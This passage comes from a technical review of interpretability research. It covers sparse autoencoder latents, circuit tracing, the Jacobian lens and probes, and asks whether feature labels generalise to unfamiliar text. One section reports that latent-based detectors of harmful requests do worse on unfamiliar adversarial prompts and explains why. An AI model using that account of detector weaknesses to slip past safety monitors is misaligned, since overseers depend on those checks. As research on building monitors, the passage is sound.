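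The Byzantine case is the most interesting for new inputs because hardly any text would make a model represent Dallas together with the Byzantine Empire instead of Texas. Later layers still used the substituted latents to find a capital, as one would expect if they treat "Texas" as a reusable part. But Haiku had already learned all these capitals, and the researchers chose by hand which latents counted as "Texas".

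Addition gives better evidence of reuse. The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer from latents for numbers near 36 and near 60. The other finds the last digit. A latent that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to latents for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. Lindsey and colleagues could label such latents quite precisely because they ran Haiku on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each latent fired.

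They then looked at where the latent for 6 and 9 fired in ordinary text. It fired in a table of astronomical observations, where adding an observation's duration to its start time gives its end time. It also fired in a citation of the journal *Polymer* with a volume number ending in 6. The year of a volume is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Nobody labelling the latent from simple sums would have thought of this citation, but the label explains why the latent fired there.

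This is the closest these studies come to showing that a label holds on an input nobody planned for. However, the transcoder's training text presumably included plenty of tables and citations, so the input was new only in the sense that the label wasn't based on it. The examples also came from places where the latent fired, so they don't show how often it fails to fire when a text requires adding 6 and 9. The shared neurons in Llama that help add months, hours and plain numbers independently support the general idea that models reuse arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues add that, for small sums, they could understand the circuit from the transcoder's weights without tracing a particular prompt.

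Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of the prompts they tried, and Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, gives the same figure. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the graph captures only part of the mechanism. Other groups can now check the method, because researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have collaborated on replications, published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents.

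### What a latent reads and what it writes

If later layers use a latent in the way its label implies, then adding its direction should make the model write about the labelled concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the labels of existing latents, which should have favoured autoencoders. A language model judged whether each steered response contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoder latents were not competitive. On a separate test of detecting concepts, the latents also did worse than directions made by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it.

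This counts against latents as steering tools, but it doesn't show that later layers don't use them. A latent that contributes properly to one word in a sentence may still be useless for controlling a whole response. The test is also mismatched, because a label usually describes the text on which a latent fires, whereas steering depends on what the latent adds to the stream.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study these two sides of a latent separately. They compare its encoder row with the model's input embeddings to see which tokens would activate it, and its decoder column with the matrix that produces the output scores to see which tokens it would promote. This requires no sample of text, so the result, unlike a label, can't depend on which excerpts someone collected. They call a latent "semantic" if its top ten tokens are mostly variants of one word,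 have similar embeddings, and stand out clearly from the others. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed this test on the output side. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents promote a recognisable set of tokens, but over half of those in the last layer do. The pattern is reversed on the input side, so early latents mostly respond to words and late ones mostly promote them. A label based on excerpts is therefore more likely to describe an early latent's role than a late one's.

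Liu and Deng then removed semantic latents one at a time, on the prompt where each was most active, and measured the change in the score of the token that the latent should promote most. They compared each with a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position with similar magnitude. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. So the decoder direction predicts part of what a latent does, at least on the prompt where the latent is most active.

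Latents that failed the test may still matter, since some could change which tokens attention heads attend to. Liu and Deng report that this kind of influence on the next layer peaks in the middle of the model. A list of promoted tokens doesn't show this influence, and attribution graphs leave it out.

### Whether the same circuit recurs

A circuit found on one prompt would be a better guide to new prompts if the same parts appeared whenever the model did the same task. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units and once with single neurons. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected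 for at least half of the examples.

| | Attention heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit, with two ways of estimating effects | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Effect on a task of removing its own circuit | About as harmful as removing another task's circuit | Much more harmful than removing another task's circuit |

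Large units recur across examples, but they do so for nearly every task, while single neurons are specific to a task but few of them recur across examples. Li and Subramani also have preliminary evidence that circuits made of latents don't combine recurrence with specificity. The circuits also depend heavily on how effects are estimated. For heads and MLPs, the two estimation methods gave circuits for the same task with an intersection over union of only 0.23, whereas one method gave circuits for two different tasks with an intersection over union of 0.56.

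Li and Subramani's low figure for neurons doesn't refute the recombination view, because a model that builds each answer from specific parts should use different circuits for different examples. Haiku's latent for numbers ending in 6 and 9, for instance, should appear in the circuit for 36 + 59 but not in the one for 41 + 22, even though both are additions. But the result does mean that someone who has traced one addition can't assume the same latents will explain the next. They would need a rule for predicting which latents a new sum should involve. The plots over all pairs of numbers provide such a rule for Haiku's additions, but nobody has anything comparable for most tasks.

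This kind of tracing may not require latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds small circuits among ordinary neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues say their method would still give useful results with neurons in place of transcoder latents.

### Directions defined by their effects

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that chooses directions by their effects on later output, not by how well they rebuild activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here gives how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when a coordinate at an earlier layer changes slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the stream at layer ℓ on token t. The lens for that layer is the average

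J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 ordinary prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ at or after t. Including later tokens lets the lens pick up words that the model might say eventually, not just next. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the direction that this gives for a word w:

d(w) = J(ℓ)ᵀ Γᵀ u(w)

Here u(w) is the vector the model uses to score w as an output, and Γ is a fixed rescaling. The larger the inner product of d(w) with an activation, the more that activation would, on average, push the model towards outputting w. Each direction's label is therefore known from the start and doesn't have to be guessed from excerpts.

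When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step prompts like this one, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "ant" direction contains some of "6".

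Another experiment comes closer to testing reuse. The researchers made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, among others, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, however, such swaps worked in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, perhaps because the model was representing it in some other way.

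The lens also helps estimate how much of an activation later layers use in this way. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken intermediate concept, then split the probe into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. A probe can thus detect a concept mainly through parts of the activation that contribute little to the task.

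Autoencoder latents differ in the same respect. Only a small fraction of them point along combinations of lens directions, and the next MLP amplifies these most. It amplifies the half least aligned with the lens about as much as random directions. These unaligned latents mostly concern syntax and other low-level details. They could still matter for routine predictions, and amplification by one MLP is only a rough sign of use, so this result doesn't show that later layers don't use half the dictionary.

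The method has one direction per token, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and it lists concepts without showing how they fit together. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, which may be a fact about the models or a weakness of the lens. In October 2026, Anthropic described a preliminary improvement called the J++ lens. Some tokens contribute very noisy slopes to the average, so the new version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns how to weight the groups, mostly by discarding those that give poor results. It finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the original, but still produces one fixed map per layer, which researchers apply to every input.

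### From studied prompts to new ones

A fixed average can be wrong for a particular input because the effect of a latent depends on what else is active. Suppose that a later neuron computes

ReLU(u + v − 1)

where u and v are the activations of two latents. If v is 1, raising u from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. If v is 0, the same change in u does nothing. A researcher who had studied only prompts with v at 1 would find the same causal effect every time and could reasonably conclude that u drives this neuron. On the first input with v at 0, that conclusion would be wrong, even though every experiment behind it was sound. And if v were 1 in half of the prompts, the average effect would be 0.5, which is right for none of them.

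Something like this happens in Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was present in the activations about as often in all of these tasks, so one could not tell from its presence on a new input whether the model was going to use it.

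Results on character counting are similarly split. A swap that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties made Sonnet report 65 characters in a line instead of 46. The same swap had no effect on where Sonnet broke lines, which also depends on the count. Moving along the curve of character counts did change line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so models may well keep this information in more than one form and use different forms for different tasks, which an experiment with one task and one form would miss.

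A better test would be to choose latents using one kind of text and measure the effect of removing them on another. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, did this with latents related to storytelling. They rated texts from 1 to 5 on the role of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the setting, and selected the latents whose average activation rose with these ratings, 2,529 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing these latents made both models worse at predicting text, especially text that people had rated as story-like. When the models were asked for stories, the removal lowered the rating for characters by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for removing as many random latents. With only the character latents removed, Llama answered a request for a story about repairing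 a bicycle with advice on how to repair one.

Later layers clearly use these latents as a group. But the random sets are a weak comparison, because Liu and colleagues matched them only in number, and a latent drawn at random from a large dictionary may hardly ever fire. The labels were also a poor guide, since some of the latents most closely tied to storytelling had labels such as "punctuation and sentence endings". Removing the latents most associated with characters damaged the ordering of events more than removing those most associated with events.

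The researchers had selected all of these latents on English text, then removed them while the models chose endings for short stories in four languages. In Gemma, accuracy fell further than with random latents in every language, by 9.1 percentage points in English, 7.6 in Russian, 5.0 in Chinese and 5.3 in Hindi. In Llama, it fell by 6.4 points in English, with no clear effect in the other three languages. This difference could not have been predicted from the English results, which had looked much the same for the two models.

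## Whether a feature keeps its meaning on unfamiliar text

People usually label a unit from a single collection of text. Even before sparse autoencoders, there was evidence that another collection could suggest a different label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran it on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

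Neuron 221 responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different sources. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described an event, and in the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one source would probably have labeled the neuron with confidence. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

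Patterns also appear in the top sentences for random directions, which presumably don't stand for anything. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the random selections.

The main reason, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, is that sentences from each source occupy a region of activation space distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell which source a sentence came from. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different region for each source. Sentences in the same region tend to be alike, so the top ten from each source have something in common whether or not the direction represents it.

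They call a direction *global* if moving along it increases some concept from any starting point, and *dataset-level* if this works only within one source's region. To look for both kinds, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of the neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had the same trend in both, compared with the 3% or so that would match by chance if the trends were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but most of the trends held in only one of the two sources.

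Because a "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of BERT's final-layer vector, it is less likely than a latent to be a unit of meaning. But people label latents in much the same way, so the study's advice to test every interpretation on several datasets applies to latents too.

### How often a latent fires when it should

A latent's sensitivity is how reliably it fires when its concept is present. To measure it, researchers need texts on which the latent should fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write these texts.

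The researchers first collect 15 excerpts that activate a latent. From these, GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new texts of the same kind. If the latent fires on "watermelon", for example, the new texts would also mention watermelons. The researchers then run the new texts through the model under study and score the latent by the fraction on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini never sees the latent's label, so a poor label can't lower the score. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the latent less likely to fire on the new texts, apparently because some labels were too general.

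Most latents did well, with an average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. But a good label score did not guarantee good sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts don't seem to be the cause. People compared 62 of the texts on which a latent failed to fire with that latent's real excerpts, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable", versus 83% of genuine excerpts.

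Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka autoencoders. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger dictionary has more latents for specific cases, and these can activate in place of a general one.

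These averages probably overstate how well the latents would do on unfamiliar text. The researchers left out latents that fired on fewer than 15 excerpts in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample in the largest dictionaries, so the scores describe common and fairly simple latents. The new texts were also meant to resemble the old ones as closely as possible. A latent that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on stranger text, and even one that passes could fail when the form of the text changes.

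A feature that detects a phrase in one language can miss its translation in another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a latent in Gemma 2 9B, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", to detect sentences containing the phrase "living room". They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The latent scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When they tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded less to every translation than to the English, and it didn't respond to the French at all.

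The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet carried over to six other languages, so latents differ a good deal in how well they transfer between languages. Arguably, the living-room latent also kept its meaning, because it represents an English phrase, or something close to it, and its label wrongly suggested a concept that any language could express. With a better label, one could have predicted the French result, but nobody could have known from English excerpts that the label should include the word "English". Anyone relying on this latent to find living rooms in French text would have missed them.

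### Probes made from a few latents

If latents match the features a model uses, they should make good inputs to a probe. An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every coordinate of an activation, so it can fit coincidences in its training examples. A probe limited to a few relevant latents is less able to fit them, so one might expect it to work better on new data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they found the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to those. They compared these latent probes with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations. Because any method wins on some tasks by luck, they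 tested whether adding latent probes to the set of standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected latents to help more when data was poor, so they cut the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. Latents did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

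Eight further tasks used test data that differed from the training data. Two used harder versions of tests of grammar and logical inference, three changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the latent probes overall. Eight tasks is a small sample, and the three with a new language are especially hard for latents tied to English. Still, labelled, reusable features should have had their clearest advantage on unfamiliar data.

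One possible cause was that the probes included irrelevant latents that happened to fit the training data. The researchers gave the labels of the top eight latents to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on the inference task, much less than it had fallen on the new data. So the main problem was with the latents themselves, including the living-room latent, which o1 had ranked first.

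In one case a single latent did better than an ordinary probe because, unlike the probe, it mostly couldn't learn the labellers' mistakes. The latent, for ungrammatical text, seemed to make many mistakes on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or not. But when three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with a quarter of the official labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was much more accurate than an ordinary probe.

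The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into the alternatives. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the activation of the last token, latent probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. When they let the latent probes use every token, the figure rose to 19.6% in a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too.

### Whether a question has an answer

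In most of these tasks, the training and test sets differed in language or wording. A more abstract concept might take quite different forms in different kinds of text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied one such concept in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They chose *answerability*, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They searched for answerability latents in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and then tested the best ones on four other datasets.

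| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|
| SQuAD (used for the search) | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | A very short passage leaves out a detail, such as where an arrest took place |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with a passage from a similar example |
| Equations | The final equation includes a variable with no given value |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of an invented person, not a famous actor |

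On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and some did fairly well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. Latents did badly on BoolQ. Rephrasing the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference to either method, so the failures came from the new kinds of question rather than small changes in wording.

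When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent that was over 80% accurate on that dataset. But it was often a different latent for each dataset, and searching on SQuAD didn't show which would work elsewhere. Combining up to five latents improved results on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Searching on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made the results considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all of one kind.

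The ordinary probes were unpredictable too. The researchers trained ten of them on different random samples of SQuAD. All ten did well on SQuAD and had similar directions, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely. A researcher who had trained only one could have got a good or bad result there largely by luck.

The model might also not represent the five datasets as examples of one concept. In the celebrity questions, the only information in the passage is that the person is a great actor, whether that person is famous or invented. Neither question is answerable by SQuAD's standard, because neither passage gives an age. The two cases differ in whether the model recognises the name, so a latent that meant "the passage doesn't contain the answer" should fail on this dataset. Poor transfer from SQuAD to celebrities may show only that the researchers grouped together several things that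 the model represents separately.

Their main results use each latent's value before the activation function sets low values to zero, so a latent could contribute even when it was off. This complicates interpretation, because a latent's label describes when it fires and doesn't cover differences among values too low to make it fire. When they used the values after the activation function, they found fewer useful latents, but the overall pattern was the same.

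### Detecting harmful requests

For safety work, a detector is most valuable on inputs designed to evade it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including an unfamiliar kind of adversarial prompt. They expected latents to do no better than an ordinary "dense" probe on familiar requests, but thought they might do better on unfamiliar ones.

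The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Single latents couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new requests from the same datasets, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The autoencoders' training data was one suspected cause of the failure. Google had trained them on the chat model's activations on ordinary pretraining text rather than conversations. When Smith and colleagues trained them further on chats, the latents closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders only on chats gave much the same result, and adding the probe's own prompts to the data made no significant difference. The lack of chat data therefore explains part of the failure, but broadening the data didn't remove the rest.

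They also trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction. Because the reconstruction is Dz, a probe direction p gives

p · Dz = (Dᵀp) · z

which is a weighted sum of all the latents. This probe therefore doesn't suffer from the choice of a few latents, and any disadvantage must come from what the reconstruction leaves out or distorts. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost 0.0018 of AUC on new requests from the familiar datasets but 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, nearly 27 times as much. With the retrained autoencoders, the second loss was still 0.039. Someone who had checked the reconstruction only on familiar requests would have thought that it kept nearly everything relevant.

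The comparison was slightly unfair to latents, because one of them had helped the team clean the training data. In an early version of the data, questions appeared only among the harmless requests. The team noticed this because a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. They removed differences of this kind before training the final probes, which presumably helped the dense probe as well. Latents were therefore useful for understanding the data, even though they made weaker detectors. Their weaker performance as detectors was one of several results that led DeepMind's team to give autoencoders a lower priority.

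### What a weak latent probe leaves open

It would be a mistake to conclude from these failures that Gemma has no representation of harmful intent. The dense probe shows that the information is in the activations, in a form that a simple inner product can read. A small example shows how latents could miss it. Let a and c be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that a harmful request has the activation

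x = 5a + 0.3c

where c indicates harmful intent and a is some more prominent property. A dictionary with a column for a but none for c would return 5a. That keeps 99.6% of the squared length of the activation, so by the usual measure the reconstruction is excellent. Leaving out c costs only 0.09 in squared error, which gives training little reason to spend a latent on it. A probe on the activation can still read c, whereas a probe on the latents can't.

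Suppose that in the probe's training data, harmful requests have a at strength 5 and harmless ones have it at strength 3. A probe on the latents will separate them perfectly by using a, and will fail only on requests where a no longer goes along with c. This would produce the pattern Smith and colleagues found in their reconstructions, with almost no loss on familiar requests and a clear loss on unfamiliar ones, but their data can't show that this is what happened.

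They give several other possible reasons. The dictionary may contain the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or its latents may capture misleading patterns as well as they capture the right ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. It depends partly on the judgement of whoever wrote the labelling rules, so a probe for it might combine small amounts of very many features. A detector limited to 20 latents would then perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary. The team thinks a mixture of these reasons is likely. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise acknowledge that even if the model's true features were known, they might give probes only a mild advantage.

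Another possibility, raised by the study of answerability, is that the dictionary contains the right latents but the search picks others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how an autoencoder computes its code, because a slower method recovered latents that autoencoders missed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations.

If the search picks the wrong latents, or the dictionary lacks some features, features could still be reusable units and the tools inadequate. But if the model has no small set of features for harmful intent, even a complete and correctly labelled list of features might not help much with detecting it, and it is one of the concepts people most want to detect. The dense probe doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a direction that separates the two groups of requests need not be one of the model's own units.

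Arguing that a model lacks a concept would require stronger evidence. Good probes on the raw activations, including nonlinear ones, should fail despite plenty of training data, and the model's behaviour should show no sign of the distinction. Even the first condition doesn't hold for harmful intent in Gemma.

### What typos do to the latents

In all of these tests, researchers chose a property in advance. Suresh and colleagues instead tested whether unfamiliar text changes the overall pattern of latents, using the small model they had trained letter by letter on simple stories without typos. They gave a chosen share of the words one typo each, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation. Then they counted how many latents fired at least once over the whole text.

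The number of active latents rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents were active than on the clean text. The researchers call the extra latents "spurious concepts" and think they become active because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

Larger models gave worse answers when there were typos in the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had a typo. Two OpenAI models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the typos. In Llama, the only one of the three whose activations the researchers could examine, more latents fired as the typos increased, but that doesn't establish that the extra latents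 caused the errors. Accuracy doesn't simply follow the number of typos. GPT-4o mini, for example, lost more accuracy when the share of words with typos rose from 0% to 5% than when it rose from 5% to 75%.

The count could also rise for more ordinary reasons. Misspelt text contains more varied letter sequences, so latents that respond accurately to particular sequences would add to the total. In Llama, a typo can also split a word into more tokens, which gives latents more chances to fire. And if a model detects typos, as GPT-5-thinking-nano seems to, a latent for typos would describe the text correctly.

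The dictionary could also create extra latents by itself. Take the dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, in which the activation (2, 0) produces the code (2, 0, 0). Suppose that a model marks misspelt words by adding 1.5 along the direction (0, 1), and that the autoencoder had no misspelt words in its training data. A misspelt word with the first feature then has the activation (2, 1.5), and the encoder computes

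Wx = (2, 0.30, −2.30)

ReLU removes the last value, which leaves two active latents instead of one. The second feature isn't present, and its latent fires only because its direction overlaps with the one for misspelling. The decoder returns (1.85, 0.26), which misses most of the 1.5. Someone looking only at the dictionary would see an extra concept and a large error, although the model has represented the word and its misspelling exactly.

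Suresh and colleagues combine these two signs, extra latents and a large error, into an *energy score* for an activation x:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data, so a typical activation contributes about 1. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of latent i and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which it fires. Rare latents count for more. A latent that normally fires on half of all examples adds nothing. With natural logarithms, a latent at strength 2 adds about 4.4 if it normally fires on one example in ten, and about 13.8 if it normally fires on one in a thousand.

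In the small model, the average score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half of the words had typos. Llama's score on the same kind of stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 with typos in 80% of words. Many individual texts with fewer typos still scored about the same as clean ones. The score was still useful for choosing training examples, more so than two established measures of how unusual an input is. Training the small model further on misspelt texts with scores in the top 30% led to a final loss over 3% lower than training it on those in the bottom 10%.

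Like the reconstruction error alone, the score can serve as a warning without any labels. It would rise, as it should, in the example with the misspelt word. But it could rise either because the model misunderstood the input or only because the dictionary described it badly. A high score therefore shows that something is unusual, but not whether the fault is in the model or the dictionary.

The experiment with stories makes these two cases especially hard to tell apart, because the typos were new to both the model and its autoencoders. Suresh and colleagues repeated their work with autoencoders trained from three other random seeds and got nearly identical energy scores. This answers the worry about seeds well, since the score doesn't depend on which latents a run finds. But all of these autoencoders learned from the same clean stories, so they could share the same fault.

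A useful control would be to train a new autoencoder on the unchanged language model's activations for both clean and misspelt text. If a few latents for misspellings replaced the unrelated latents, the problem would have been in the old autoencoder. If misspelt words about a dog still activated latents for unrelated subjects, the researchers' interpretation would be much more plausible.

They also tried to correct the latents in Llama by training it further on question-answering passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with mistakes, so that its latents on these passages became more like those on the clean versions. The share of exactly correct answers on the passages with mistakes rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. However, the share on clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with mistakes in the text.

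A cleaner test would be to remove the extra latents directly while keeping the reconstruction error in place. If they are concepts that distract the model, removing them should improve its predictions on misspelt text, and by more than removing other equally active latents would. If its predictions get worse, the extra latents must have been carrying information the model needed to read the text.

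## Whether a fixed set of features can describe new combinations

Most new sentences combine familiar ideas. A model may never have read a cake recipe in the form of a court judgment, but it has read many recipes and judgments. No training set could include more than a small share of such combinations. A thousand concepts taken five at a time give about 8 trillion of them. Paulo and Belrose trained their autoencoders on 8 billion tokens. Even if every token had introduced a different combination, the training data would have covered only about 0.1% of them.

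New combinations of familiar features are therefore the main test of Olah's recombination argument, because the existing labels should be able to describe them. If a dictionary fails on typos or a foreign language, a defender of reusable features can reply that the text contains features nobody has found yet. That reply doesn't work when every feature in the input is familiar and already labeled. The test applies to the dictionary's code for the combination, which could be wrong even if the language model handles the combination well.

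### Two features at once

In the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, the encoder was exact as long as only one feature was active. Now suppose that the first and second features are both active with strength 2. The activation is

2d₁ + 2d₂ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1.73) = (1, 1.73)

and the encoder computes

Wx = (1, 1, −2)

ReLU sets the last value to zero, leaving the code (1, 1, 0). The first two features each get half their correct strength because the overlap between their directions lowers each reading by 1. The decoder then returns (0.5, 0.87), half of the activation.

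The activation contains enough information to do better than a fixed formula. We can search all the codes without negative numbers that rebuild the activation exactly for the one with the smallest sum. The three directions add up to zero, so the candidates are (2, 2, 0), (3, 3, 1) and so on, and the smallest is (2, 2, 0), the correct answer. This search uses the dictionary D but not the encoder, so it doesn't depend on which combinations the encoder was trained on.

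A computer can carry out the search in small steps. It starts with a code of zeros and finds the part of the activation that the current code doesn't rebuild. It takes the inner product of that part with each direction, adds two thirds of each result to the matching entry of the code, and sets any negative entries to zero. As it repeats these steps, the first two entries rise from 0 to 0.67, 1.11 and 1.41 and approach 2, while the third stays at 0. An encoder is like a single step of this procedure without the later corrections.

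The search also has limits. If we allowed negative strengths, −2 of the third feature alone would rebuild the same activation with a smaller total. And if all three features were active with strength 2, they would cancel to (0, 0), and no method could recover their strengths. *Compressed sensing* is the mathematical study of when a long list of numbers, most of them zero, can be recovered from fewer measurements. Its central condition is that no two sparse codes produce the same activation, or nearly the same one. Random directions meet this condition with high probability if the space has enough dimensions.

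### Encoded as directions but not readable with one

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* applies this theory to language models, in which, as Garg and colleagues also point out, features can be encoded as directions without being readable with an inner product. If k of m concepts are active, a method that solves for each code needs a number of dimensions proportional to

k log(m/k)

whereas reading every concept with an inner product needs at least a number proportional to

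(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the first formula gives about 920 dimensions and the second about 20,000. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. With that many dimensions, a model could represent every concept as a direction even if linear probes could not read all of them reliably.

Both figures are rough because the constants in the formulas are unknown and are treated here as 1. In the researchers' simulations, recovery started to work at about twice the number of dimensions the first formula gives, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The comparison also depends heavily on k. If only ten of the million concepts are active, the second formula gives 500 dimensions, so Llama's stream might be large enough for linear reading. Nobody knows the true k for a language model, and the number of latents active on a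 token is an unreliable estimate because it depends partly on how researchers trained the dictionary.

### Leaving out one pair

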